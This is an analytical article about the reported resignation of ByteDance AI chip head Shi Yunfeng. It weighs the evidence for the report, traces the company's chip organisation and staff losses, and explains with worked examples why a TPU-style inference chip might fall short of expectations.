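# The resignation of ByteDance AI chip chief Shi Yunfeng

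## What was reported about the resignation

Shi Yunfeng (施云峰) leads the teams that design AI chips and data processing units at ByteDance, the Beijing-based parent company of the short-video app TikTok. In November 2026, the Chinese business news outlet LatePost reported that Shi had submitted his resignation and was handing over his duties. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, summarized the report in English on 13 November in the two-paragraph *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which links to LatePost's post on the social network Weibo.

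According to a summary by TechNode, Shi joined ByteDance in 2018 and reports to Yang Zhenyuan, the head of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business. TechNode also reported that the company's own AI chip performed below expectations this year and that the team is now working on a successor.

### Why an internet company has a chip chief

ByteDance earns most of its money from apps and also runs Doubao, the most popular AI chat app in China. Bloomberg reported in November that the company plans to spend up to $70 billion as it tries to catch up with the leading American AI laboratories, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似 Meta Muse 的 AI 助手*. Volcano Engine sells computing and AI services to other businesses, including carmakers. By April 2026, more than seven million cars had Doubao's model on board.

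All of this needs a great deal of inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A company trains a model occasionally, but it pays for inference every time someone types a question, and Doubao has more than 200 million users a day.

Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for this work. Nvidia's graphics chips dominate the market, and anyone with enough money and an export licence can buy them. Engineers design a custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), for one customer or one task rather than for general sale. Because they know in advance which calculations the chip will perform, they can build those into the circuits and leave other things out, which saves time and electricity. But the chip is less flexible, since nobody can rewire it once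 it is finished, even if the models change.

ByteDance seems to want its own chips to cut costs and secure its supply. In February 2026, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *不再受制於美方斷供 字節跳動自研晶片團隊已超千人* that the company planned to spend 160 billion yuan on AI that year, including 85 billion on buying and developing AI processors. It also cited an industry estimate that a successful in-house inference chip could cut the cost of running Doubao's model by more than 40%. The estimate assumes mass production, so the saving is only projected. Supply is a concern because US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

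ByteDance faces the same pressures, apart from export controls, when it buys ordinary server processors. Mo and Potkin (2026), in *ByteDance develops custom AI chips as global CPU shortages intensify*, reported for Reuters that ByteDance's suppliers, Intel and AMD, had raised their prices by 10% to 35% from one quarter to the next, and that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. ByteDance responded by speeding up work on its own central processor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are doing the same, so ByteDance is not unusual in employing chip designers.

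ByteDance's chip team works mainly on design, according to a source quoted by 鍾 in *字節跳動晶片團隊將啟動規模化招聘 多款雲端晶片已量產部署*. The chips are manufactured by a foundry, a company such as TSMC, Samsung or SMIC that produces chips to other firms' designs. Outside design houses sometimes help. In 2024, for instance, TMTPost's *ByteDance Partners With Broadcom to Develop Advanced AI Chips* described a plan for ByteDance to work with the American firm Broadcom on an AI processor that TSMC would manufacture.

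Tape-out is the point at which designers send a finished chip design to the foundry. The foundry then produces sample chips, engineers test them, and mass production follows only if the results are good enough. Industry analysts cited by 鲍 in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点* say that getting from final design to mass production usually takes 18 to 24 months. So a chip that has reached tape-out exists as a complete design, and perhaps as a few samples, but it may be a long way from being used in a data centre.

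Shi's other product, the data processing unit (DPU), is a chip that takes over a server's networking, storage and security work from its main processor.

### The missing details

TechNode's summary gives no reason for the resignation. It also lacks:

- Shi's destination, if he has one
- the name of a replacement, or any sign of whether one person will take over both teams
- his last day
- a comment from ByteDance, Yang or Shi
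- any description of LatePost's sources

The most important omission is the reason for Shi's resignation. The published account does not report that the disappointing chip led to it, though readers will naturally connect the two because the summary covers both in two short paragraphs.

Later coverage has not filled these gaps, and as of early December 2026 neither ByteDance nor Shi appears to have confirmed or denied the report. 虎嗅网's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026), a long article on ByteDance's personnel changes published on 2 December, lists about a dozen people who had left or stepped back, but not Shi. His absence is weak evidence against the report, since the article covers apps and AI models, not chips. The chip programme is evidently continuing. Also on 2 December, Reuters reported that ByteDance planned to put more money into its own AI chips while still buying from the Chinese suppliers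 Huawei and Cambricon, according to IT之家's *字节跳动朱文佳：未来国产卡可能会为大规模 AI 训练提供关键支撑*.

The coverage of Shi's resignation also gives little of his biography. He joined ByteDance in 2018, a year before it began building its AI chip team, but the coverage does not say what he did in that first year or where he worked before. On the same day, 13 November, *消息称火山引擎副总裁张鑫即将离职*, a short item in the Chinese edition of TMTPost (钛媒体), relayed news that Zhang Xin, a vice-president of Volcano Engine, was also about to leave. It gave more of Zhang's background, listing Tsinghua University, a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Google, and a start-up that ByteDance bought in 2020. Shi and Zhang were both senior people in Yang's part of the company, but neither report connects their departures.

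### How much one report establishes

The public evidence for the resignation comes from LatePost. TechNode attributed the news to LatePost in its opening sentence and cited no reporting of its own, so the two count as one source.

Earlier coverage does support the description of Shi's job. In February 2026 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動晶片團隊 擴至千人*, which drew on two mainland outlets, named him as head of the AI chip and DPU teams and said that he would now report directly to Yang. (It dates the start of ByteDance's chip business to 2020, a year later than TechNode's date for the AI chip team. Perhaps the two outlets were counting from different events.)

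The agreement on Shi's job title matters because stories of this kind often get the title wrong. A week before the Shi report, a rumour correctly said that Su Jie had left Volcano Engine, but described him as the head of research and development for its car business. A person close to Volcano Engine then told reporters that Su had never held that post and had stopped managing a team months earlier, according to 凤凰网's *火山引擎苏杰被曝离职，知情人士称“汽车业务研发一号位”说法不准确* (2026).

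The main claim in another LatePost story from the same autumn was later confirmed. On 22 September LatePost reported a reorganisation of a team that works on Doubao's conversations. Smaller accounts turned this into mass layoffs, with half the team gone. Two days later Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, rejected the layoffs story but confirmed the reorganisation. The team had fewer than 50 people, the change affected 11 of them, and three left the company, according to IT之家's *豆包公关负责人刘星回应“裁员、对话团队砍掉一半”传闻*. This is only one case, but it counts in LatePost's favour.

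Judging by the case of Zhou Chang, a denial from ByteDance would not have settled whether Shi had resigned. Zhou was a senior technical leader in Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's AI models, and his work included video generation. In late October a rumour spread that he had submitted his resignation and would start a company. On 26 October a person close to ByteDance said Zhou had not left, according to 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026). 红星新闻's *接近字节人士：核心AI研发负责人周畅没有离职* (2026) carried the same denial that evening. Five days later the outlet Z Finance reported that Zhou had left to start a company in "physical AI", with money from a leading dollar fund. ByteDance had not responded to the new report when 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed it. By December 虎嗅网 was reporting the departure as fact and naming the colleague who had taken over Zhou's duties.

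The denial could have been true, because the rumour was that Zhou had submitted his resignation and the reply was only that he had not left. Both are normally true of anyone working through a handover. LatePost likewise reports that Shi has resigned and is handing over his work, so a statement from someone close to the company that he still works at ByteDance would not contradict the report.

In the other, messier case, the outlet 鞭牛士 reported on 20 November that two well-known executives, Xie Xin and Zhang Nan, would leave. Xie runs the office software Feishu. Zhang, a former chief executive of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, by then ran the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. According to *消息称张楠与谢欣将从字节跳动离职，字节方面响应* (杨, 2026), the report also named Zhi Ying as the successor at Jianying and Zhu Jun at Jimeng.

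This time ByteDance itself denied the report, within hours and to several newsrooms. It told 凤凰网 that the information was inaccurate, and employees told the same outlet that both executives still appeared in the internal staff directory (*抖音前CEO张楠、飞书创始人谢欣被曝离职，字节跳动回应*, 2026). Xie called the story fake and complained that replying to people was wasting his time. He also changed his WeChat ID to a message saying that the day's news was false (吕, *字节高管辟谣离职*, 2026).

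The denial has held up so far for Xie, but only partly for Zhang. Less than two weeks later, Zhi Ying was running the Jianying group, as the disputed report had predicted, and Zhang had stayed at ByteDance as an internal adviser on company culture and management. "Inaccurate" fairly described the claim that she would leave the company, but it could have misled readers into thinking that nothing was happening.

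So a flat denial is informative when the person concerned makes it, as Xie did, and much less so when it comes from an unnamed insider or covers several claims at once. Silence is harder to interpret. ByteDance replied quickly to the reports about Xie and Zhang Nan, but it apparently did not deny the second report about Zhou Chang, which later accounts confirmed. Given that pattern, the lack of any denial about Shi makes LatePost's report somewhat more credible. But Shi is far less famous than a former head of Douyin, so fewer reporters will have pressed for an answer, and TechNode does not mention whether anybody asked. The company also tends not to comment on its chips. In May, it did not answer Reuters' questions about its central processor.

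Shi probably handed in his resignation. The report comes from a serious outlet, its claim is specific, and the details that outsiders can compare with earlier coverage mostly match. The evidence that he has since left is much weaker. Someone who resigns may retract the resignation, stay for a long handover or, as Zhang Nan did, move to a different post inside the company.

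## The chip organisation and its earlier departures

Whenever Shi goes, he will leave a chip organisation of more than 1,000 people. Sources disagree about when it began.

LatePost dates the AI chip team to 2019, while several Chinese-language outlets date the chip business as a whole to 2020. In March 2021 Reuters reported that ByteDance had posted dozens of chip-related job advertisements. A source told the agency that the company hoped to develop data-centre chips based on designs from Arm, a British firm that licenses processor designs, but that the plan was at an early stage. Tech Brew's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Hatching Plans to Develop AI Chips* (2021), which relayed the story, suggested that ByteDance wanted a fallback in case the United States treated it as it had treated Huawei.

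*China's ByteDance to launch AI chip, negotiating production with Samsung* (Reuters, 2026) gives a later date for the start of the company's chip efforts, "at least 2022", when it began hiring chip staff in earnest. The efforts must have started before then, since Reuters had reported on the job advertisements a year earlier. The dates are compatible if a small AI chip team formed in 2019, ByteDance made chips a separate business in 2020, and large-scale recruitment followed two years later. That sequence is a guess, but it affects how slow the programme looks. ByteDance took seven years to get its AI chip to tape-out if we count from 2019, but only about four if we count from 2022, when most of the engineers probably started to arrive.

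By July 2022 the team had three groups, for server chips, AI chips and imaging chips. ByteDance had hired a former senior Qualcomm employee to run the server group and recruited engineers from Arm and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, according to TechNode's *ByteDance is hiring engineers to develop chips* (2022). It was also hiring for chip security, processor core design and analysis of how well AI models run on a chip.

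### Size and product lines

The best available headcount is from February 2026. According to 聯合新聞網, the chip team then had more than 1,000 people, including more than 500 developing AI chips and about 200 working on central processors (CPUs). Several outlets published these numbers, but their reports are not independent. 聯合新聞網 credited IT之家 and a column in the business outlet 36Kr, and Chen's *ByteDance expands chip team to 1,000, advancing four major design lines* also draws on 36Kr.

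The organisation had four product lines:

- AI chips, mainly for running Doubao's model
- CPUs for general computing in data centres
- VPUs, for decoding video and moderating content
- DPUs, for data-centre networking

聯合新聞網 expands VPU as "vector processing unit", while 鍾 has "video processing unit". The second is almost certainly right, given what the chip does and that Reuters had listed video decoding among ByteDance's chip projects the year before. The 2022 imaging group may have grown into this line, although neither outlet makes the connection.

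Subtracting the AI and CPU engineers leaves roughly 300 people for VPUs, DPUs and everything else. Shi led both the AI chip and DPU teams, so he was responsible for at least half of the organisation and perhaps as much as four-fifths. The range is wide because the coverage gives no headcount for the DPU team, and "more than 500" and "more than 1,000" are both minimums.

The organisation was still growing in February. 鍾 relayed a report by the outlet 藍鯨新聞 that ByteDance was about to recruit chip architects and other designers on a large scale in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. The report's source also said that several early projects had gone into mass production and that several of the team's designs had succeeded at their first tape-out, meaning the engineers did not have to correct them and pay for another round of samples.

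This is a flattering account from an unnamed source at the start of a recruitment drive, and it doesn't identify the chips. They were presumably not the AI chip that later disappointed, because that design only reached tape-out in 2026. Reuters has been inconsistent about the team's output. In September 2025 it reported that ByteDance's released chips could handle only inference, and that the company had launched fewer than Alibaba or Baidu. Five months later it wrote that ByteDance had "yet to launch its own chip". Reuters may have meant only AI accelerators in the later story, in which case it must have used "inference" loosely in the earlier one.

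### The Singapore unit

Around the end of August 2025, many of the chip designers learned that they belonged to a Singapore unit. Potkin and Mo reported for Reuters that employees, many of them in Beijing and Shanghai, found out when ByteDance moved them into a new group on its internal messaging platform. TMTPost's *ByteDance Moves Chip Design Staff Under Singapore Unit* (2025) described them as "technically employed" in the Singapore unit. Neither account suggests that the engineers had to move to Singapore.

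Potkin and Mo suggested that the arrangement might help ByteDance access advanced chip technology. Since late 2023, US rules have stopped companies based in mainland China from having TSMC make AI chips above certain performance thresholds. A design team that belongs to a Singapore company might be in a better position, at least in theory. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and this is the reporters' interpretation, not an aim the company has stated.

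The unit may be Picoheart, a company that ByteDance registered in Singapore in December 2023, shortly after those rules appeared. Picoheart had already bought 9.5% of Innostar, a Chinese maker of memory chips. But Reuters' sources did not name the unit, and the agency could not establish how many of the chip designers belonged to it. Reuters' evidence therefore supports neither the name nor the number in the claim that about 1,000 chip staff moved to Picoheart. The number is plausible, because it is close to the size of the whole chip organisation a few months later. If it is right, nearly every chip designer at ByteDance was in the Singapore unit, and Shi's teams must have made up much of it.

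### A direct line to Yang Zhenyuan

Wang Jian headed the whole chip business until early 2026, when ByteDance removed it from Wang's responsibilities. Shi and Yu Hongbin, who was responsible for the CPU project, then began reporting directly to Yang Zhenyuan, whom 聯合新聞網 described as a company vice-president. 聯合新聞網 did not give a reason for the change or mention a new job for Wang.

Yang's exact position is somewhat unclear. TechNode called him the head of Volcano Engine in November, but KrASIA's *ByteDance reorganizes AI business* gave that title to Tan Dai in July. Tan may run the cloud business day to day while Yang oversees it among other things, though neither outlet explains the overlap. The July reorganisation put Volcano Engine's product team under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, and gave Tan a new unit selling to businesses. Shi apparently kept his place in the hierarchy, since LatePost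 still described him as reporting to Yang in November.

The change in February made Shi more important. Before then, if the leader of the AI chip team left, Wang, whose job was chips, could look after the work. Now the next person up is Yang, who is also responsible for a cloud business. Yu, the only other chip leader whom the February coverage places at Shi's level, has a CPU to finish. Shi's resignation therefore leaves both the AI chip and the DPU without their leader, with no head of chips to step in.

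That argument rests on the organisation chart and is easy to overstate. Shi's resignation does not stop the work of more than 500 engineers. A group of that size must have people in charge of circuit design, testing and software, and any of them might be able to take over. The coverage does not name them or show how far Shi made the technical decisions himself. Someone who mainly hired people, managed budgets and dealt with Yang would be easier to replace than the person who chose the chip's design. That difference could matter a good deal because a successor chip is in development.

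### Lu Shan and Luo Layong

At least two senior people left ByteDance's chip work before Shi: Lu Shan, who founded the chip company BlueCore Computing, and Luo Layong. It is hard to trace who took over from them. The February coverage names Wang, Shi and Yu as the people running chips, but does not mention Lu or Luo or identify whom the three replaced. Yu might have taken over work from Lu, Luo or the unnamed Qualcomm recruit of 2022, or might be that recruit.

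It is also unclear what happened to their projects. The CPU line has continued. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Eyes Next-Gen In-House CPU for 2H27 Mass Production* (2026) reports that ByteDance has used an early version of its own CPU internally since late 2025, although a source in the Reuters story carried as Deccan Herald's *ByteDance Custom Chips* said in May that the CPU project was still at an early stage. Neither account connects the chip to Lu or Luo. A ByteDance chip that had survived the loss of its leader would be reassuring for Shi's teams, but the CPU can't be counted as an example without knowing who led it.

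### The wider loss of AI staff

Shi resigned in a year when many AI specialists left ByteDance. etnet's *字節跳動據報向Seed團隊提供特殊股票，以防止競爭對手挖角* (2026) reported on 27 May that nearly 70 technical staff had left Seed over the previous year, about 30 of whom had gone to Tencent. The figure of nearly 70 recurs in the coverage, but it covers only Seed.

Six months later, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gave the same number, again as a count for "the past year". ChinaTechNews took it from the outlet Tech Planet, which had taken it from earlier reporting by Jiemian News. It is therefore probably the May figure, which would exclude everyone who left in the summer and autumn. It also covers part of 2025, so it is a poor total for 2026.

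The "100-plus" in ChinaTechNews' headline refers to senior engineers and executives who left China's leading internet companies over the year, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Adding it to the 70 would count some people twice.

虎嗅网 names people who left in the second half of 2026 but gives no total. Besides Zhou Chang, Seed lost Huang Wenhao, who led model evaluation, and Fu Yue, who supplied training data. Shi Yang (unconnected to Shi Yunfeng's team) left TRAE, ByteDance's AI coding product, in September and started an office-software company with Fu. Investors valued it at about $200 million in its first funding round. Several people also left the group that develops generative AI for ByteDance's commercial business.

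None of these sources mentions a chip engineer. The closest are the infrastructure specialists who went from Seed to Tencent, but they work on the systems that train and run models, and ChinaTechNews does not describe any of them as a chip designer. Shi's teams report to Yang and are not part of Seed, so a count of Seed's departures would not include resignations from them. The code name SeedChip, which Reuters gave for a ByteDance inference chip in February, could easily give the false impression that the chip teams belong to Seed.

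虎嗅网's explanation for the departures does not obviously fit Shi either. It argues that senior people mostly left because ByteDance had merged or abolished the units they ran. Zhou, for instance, left two months after the company merged the team working on vision and language models into its main model group. In the known change to Shi's position, he kept both teams and moved a step closer to the top.

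ByteDance has tried to keep its model researchers. In May it offered Seed staff the option to buy special "Doubao shares" at $13 each, the first shares it had tied to a single part of the business, according to the Financial Times report that etnet relayed.

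## The AI chip that fell short of expectations

ByteDance modelled its AI chip on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), according to TechNode's summary of the LatePost report. The company wanted better performance and power efficiency on its own AI workloads. The design reached tape-out in 2026, but its performance then fell short of expectations. TechNode does not explain what those expectations were, and gives no clock speed, memory size or power figure. The expectations may have been too high.

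"Modelled on the TPU" is also a fairly loose description, because Google has been making TPUs for more than a decade. Their peak speed has risen from 46 trillion operations a second in the TPU v2 of 2017 to 4,614 trillion in the Ironwood of 2025, although Ironwood reaches that figure with lower-precision numbers. The basic design has changed much less. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU since. Google has published that design in enough detail to show how such a chip works and where it can go wrong.

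### Multiplying matrices in a grid

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. To produce an answer, a chip multiplies incoming data by the weights and adds up the products, billions of times. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the first full description of a TPU, explains that reading numbers from a large on-chip memory uses much more power than doing arithmetic on them. Google's engineers therefore wanted to read each number once and use it many times.

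Their solution was a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. It works like this:

1. The weights move into the grid from the top until every cell holds one. They stay there.
2. The input numbers enter from the left, each row starting one clock cycle after the row above.
3. In each cycle, a cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above. It sends the new sum down and the unchanged input to the right.
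4. Finished sums leave at the bottom, where a separate memory collects them.

For example, a grid of four cells might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and receive the inputs 5 and 6. In the first cycle, the top-left cell multiplies 5 by 1 and sends the result, 5, down. In the second, the bottom-left cell multiplies 6 by 3, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23. In the same cycle, the input 5 moves right to the top-right cell, which multiplies it by 2 and sends 10 down. In the third, the input 6 moves right to the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 and outputs 34. The grid has multiplied a row of inputs by a matrix, and the chip had to read each input only once.

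Google's first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so each input was read once and used in 256 multiplications. Loading a new set of weights took 256 cycles. To hide this delay, the grid could load a second set while it used the first. It could run without a break if it had 256 rows of input for each set of weights, but with only one row it ran for one cycle and then sat idle for most of the next 255.

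### Planning every movement of data

Most of a TPU serves to keep its grid of multipliers supplied with data. In the first TPU, a 24-megabyte buffer for intermediate results took up almost a third of the chip, the multipliers a quarter, and the control circuits only 2%.

The weights of a large model don't fit on the chip, so they are stored in separate memory beside it. TPUs since v2 have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed very close to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read or write each second.

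On many processors, small memories called caches automatically keep copies of recently used data. A TPU instead relies on its compiler, the software that translates a model into the chip's instructions, to plan data movement in advance. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's compiler, XLA, does this. XLA cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into on-chip memory and inserts commands to copy each tile from HBM. Smaller pieces then move into registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units. While the chip works on one tile, a copying unit can fetch the next. A signal marks the end of each copy, and a program that needs the data sooner has to wait.

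The compiler also merges consecutive operations. For example, a layer might multiply two matrices, add a number to every result and then replace negative values with zero. Three separate programs would write intermediate results to HBM and read them back twice. A merged program keeps those results on the chip and writes only the final result to HBM.

### What a TPU gives up

The first TPU had no caches, no branch prediction (guessing which instruction will come next) and no multithreading (switching between several streams of instructions). These features raise a processor's average speed, but they use space and energy and make response times less consistent. One Google application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the TPU ran at 80% of its maximum throughput, compared with 42% for an Intel server processor and 37% for an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU). The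 comparison used machines from 2015, so it can't show how a TPU-style chip would compare with a current GPU.

This design makes a TPU less flexible than a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads and can work on some while others wait for memory. A TPU is much less able to compensate if the compiler's schedule is poor. *TorchTPU*, a 2026 description of software for running programs written in the PyTorch framework on TPUs, notes that the compiler and runtime also assume that they have the dimensions of all the data before the program starts. Prompts vary in length, so engineers have to pad the short ones or prepare several versions of the program.

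Google also changes the TPU's instruction format between generations, so engineers must recompile old programs for each new chip. A company that controls its own software can tolerate this. ByteDance could do the same, but it would have to write much of the software that Nvidia supplies with its chips.

Nvidia's GPUs now multiply matrices in a grid, as TPUs do. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) explains that these GPUs contain small units that use a similar systolic method, except that the weights move through the grid along with the inputs. A company that builds its own TPU-style chip is therefore competing with GPUs that already have the TPU's best-known feature.

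### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They are not ByteDance's specification, which the company has not published.

Suppose that a chip has four arrays of 128 by 128 cells and runs at 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

- 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 cells
- 65,536 × 2 × 1 billion = about 131 trillion operations a second

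Google has made fairly similar chips. TPU v3, from 2018, had four arrays of that size, a peak of 123 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) describes an inference chip, TPUv4i, that also had four.

Now give the imaginary chip a language model to run. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that each token uses 30 billion parameters (the "active" ones, since many models use only part of themselves for any given token). At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the chip has to read 30 gigabytes from memory for every token. It also has to do 60 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. If its memory delivers 1.5 terabytes a second, there are two limits on its speed when it serves a single request:

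- memory: 1,500 gigabytes ÷ 30 gigabytes = 50 tokens a second
- arithmetic: 131 trillion ÷ 60 billion = about 2,180 tokens a second

The lower limit applies, so the chip generates 50 tokens a second and uses about 2% of its arithmetic capacity, even though it is working properly. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) makes the general point that a giant chip with a high peak speed may still generate text slowly.

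When a chip reads the user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, unlike when it writes an answer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the imaginary chip would need 0.02 seconds to read the weights and 0.46 seconds for the arithmetic. So arithmetic can limit a chip's speed when it reads a prompt, even if memory bandwidth limits it when it writes the answer.

Serving many requests together, or batching, brings the two limits closer. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. In the simplest case:

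| Requests together | Tokens a second, total | Tokens a second, per request | Arithmetic capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| 8 | 400 | 50 | 18% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 | 73% |
| 44 | 2,180 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 2,180 | 22 | 100% |

Adding users barely slows responses until the batch reaches about 44 requests. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are full and everyone's response slows down. Google's first TPU had so little memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity that a simple network would have needed a batch of about 1,350 to keep it fully busy. Its most heavily used application ran in batches of 200, because larger batches would have made users wait too long.

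The table overstates the chip's speed because it leaves out the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model keeps for each conversation and that grows with the length of the text. Requests share the model's weights, but each has its own cache. If each cache took up one gigabyte, the chip would have to read 74 gigabytes at every step for a batch of 44, and its total output would fall from 2,180 tokens a second to about 890. At that cache size, it could not exceed 1,500 tokens a second with any number of requests.

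A similar problem arises with mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 256 experts. If two requests need different experts, the chip has to read both sets, so batching saves less than the table suggests.

### How a working chip can disappoint

The arithmetic units can sit idle for reasons besides memory. The Google chip described in Jouppi and colleagues' 2017 paper was a success, on average 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary processors, but it usually ran far below its peak of 92 trillion operations a second. On six Google applications, Jouppi and colleagues measured between 2.8 and 86 trillion, with a mean of 21.4 trillion. One image-recognition network reached only 14.1 trillion. On that network, the grid was active for less than half of the cycles, and about half of its cells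 held no useful weights during those active cycles because some of the network's layers were too narrow to fill it.

A bigger grid can make this worse, even though it raises the chip's peak speed. Google's engineers calculated how enlarging the grid from 256 to 512 cells on each side would affect a 600 by 600 matrix. The matrix would need four tiles instead of nine, but each would take four times as long, so the total time would rise from 18 to 32 microseconds.

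The path that carries weights into the arrays can also be too narrow. The first TPU took in one row of 256 weights per cycle. If each array in the worked example likewise took in one row of 128, the four together could accept only 512 gigabytes a second, a third of what the memory could supply. A single request would then get about 17 tokens a second instead of 50, unless the designers widened the path or bypassed the arrays. This sort of fault would not show up in the chip's headline specifications.

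Too little memory bandwidth is the most obvious possible reason for a chatbot chip to fall short. In the example, cutting bandwidth from 1.5 to 1 terabyte a second slows a single request from 50 tokens a second to 33, however fast the arithmetic units are. When Google's engineers modelled changes to its first TPU, quadrupling memory bandwidth made six applications three times faster on average, but quadrupling the clock speed did almost nothing for four of them.

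Chip designers don't all fit more memory partly because HBM is expensive and getting more so. Ma and Patterson show that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, before the general surge in memory prices in 2026. A team choosing its memory two years before production has to guess what it will be able to buy.

Weak links between chips matter when a model is too big for one chip. If the 30 billion active parameters belong to a 300-billion-parameter model spread evenly over four chips, each chip reads a quarter of the active weights per token. This takes 5 milliseconds, so the group could in theory write 200 tokens a second. But the chips must also exchange results. If the model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, a delay of 5 microseconds per exchange reduces the speed to about 180 tokens a second, and a delay of 20 microseconds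 reduces it to 135. Faster arithmetic would not help. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, treats this synchronisation delay as a separate constraint alongside memory bandwidth, memory capacity and computing power.

For most of these messages, delay matters more than the volume of data because the messages are small and frequent. Ma and Patterson point out that engineers built the networks of training machines mainly to carry large volumes. A designer who copied the links of an older training TPU could therefore give too little priority to reducing delay.

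Software is another factor, because a TPU-style chip depends unusually heavily on its compiler, and compilers take years to mature. Google checks its XLA compiler with nearly 200,000 test cases, yet Cano and colleagues report that their new methods had led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 findings under review. With the worst of these bugs, the program finishes without crashing but gives slightly wrong numbers. If XLA still has such bugs after about a decade of use, ByteDance's compiler can hardly have been finished when the first samples arrived.

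*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) ranks compilers among the main lessons of Google's programme. Architects would like a good compiler before the chip exists, but the paper notes that much of the progress comes afterwards, when compiler writers can time their code on real hardware. The first TPU, for example, used all of its 24-megabyte buffer for its first 18 months, until a better method of allocating the space cut the largest application's needs to 14 megabytes. Poor early results may therefore reflect the software more than the chip, and they can improve without a new tape-out.

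Samples may also miss their clock speed or power target. A clock of 0.8 GHz instead of 1 GHz would lower the arithmetic limit in the example from about 2,180 to 1,750 tokens a second. This would slow large batches and long prompts, but a single request would still run at 50 tokens a second. Excess power consumption may not slow an individual chip, but it could reduce the number of chips ByteDance can fit into a data centre with a fixed electricity supply. Google's first TPU still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load, because the short schedule had left no time for many energy-saving features.

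Finally, a chip can meet its specification and still arrive too late. Designing, making and installing an accelerator takes two to three years, according to the 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, and neural networks grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, according to *Ten Lessons*. At that rate, the 30-billion-parameter model in the example would grow to about 68 billion active parameters in two years and 101 billion in three. The same memory would deliver about 22 tokens a second after two years and 15 after three. These estimates are rough because the growth rate is an average from before ChatGPT, but the direction seems right. Long prompts and models that write out lengthy reasoning before answering have also increased the demand for memory.

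The American chip companies Cerebras and Groq filled large chips with fast on-chip memory to avoid using external memory. Ma and Patterson write that this was a plausible choice a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies later had to add external memory.

Google's experience is more encouraging. It deployed TPU v2 in 2017, before the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had been published. By 2026, Transformers made up 74% of the work on its training TPUs, and the original design still suited them, although Google had changed its proportions a great deal and given each chip about ten times as much memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Ironwood as a turn towards inference and reports that Google's eighth generation has separate chips for training and inference.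 A TPU-style design can evidently handle modern models, but whether a particular chip does so depends on quantities that ByteDance has not disclosed for its own.

None of the coverage identifies which of these problems ByteDance had, or whether it had several. The company's decision to develop a successor could mean that the memory or links were inadequate, since only a new design could change them, but chip companies normally start on the next generation even when the current one is doing well.

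### SeedChip and the February targets

Reuters may have reported some of the original ambitions in its SeedChip story of 11 February 2026, which said that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture the chip. Two people familiar with the matter said that ByteDance aimed to receive samples by the end of March. One of them and another person said that it aimed to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026. A single source said that ByteDance would gradually increase production to 350,000, but the story gave no date for this.

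A ByteDance spokesperson said the information about the chip project was inaccurate but did not elaborate. Samsung declined to comment. The spokesperson could have been disputing Samsung's role, the schedule, the quantities or the code name, so the denial gives little reason to reject any one of them. If LatePost is right, the spokesperson can't have meant that ByteDance had no AI chip on the way.

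The chip that LatePost reported had fallen short of expectations is probably SeedChip, but this is an inference, as TechNode's summary does not use the code name. LatePost and Reuters both described an AI accelerator of ByteDance's own that was due to reach an important stage in 2026. In February, 聯合新聞網 covered Shi's team and SeedChip in the same article. It said the team's AI chips were mainly for running Doubao's model, which is the sort of work Reuters said ByteDance intended SeedChip to do. However, the article drew on Reuters for the chip and on other outlets for the team, so it is not a source for a link between them.

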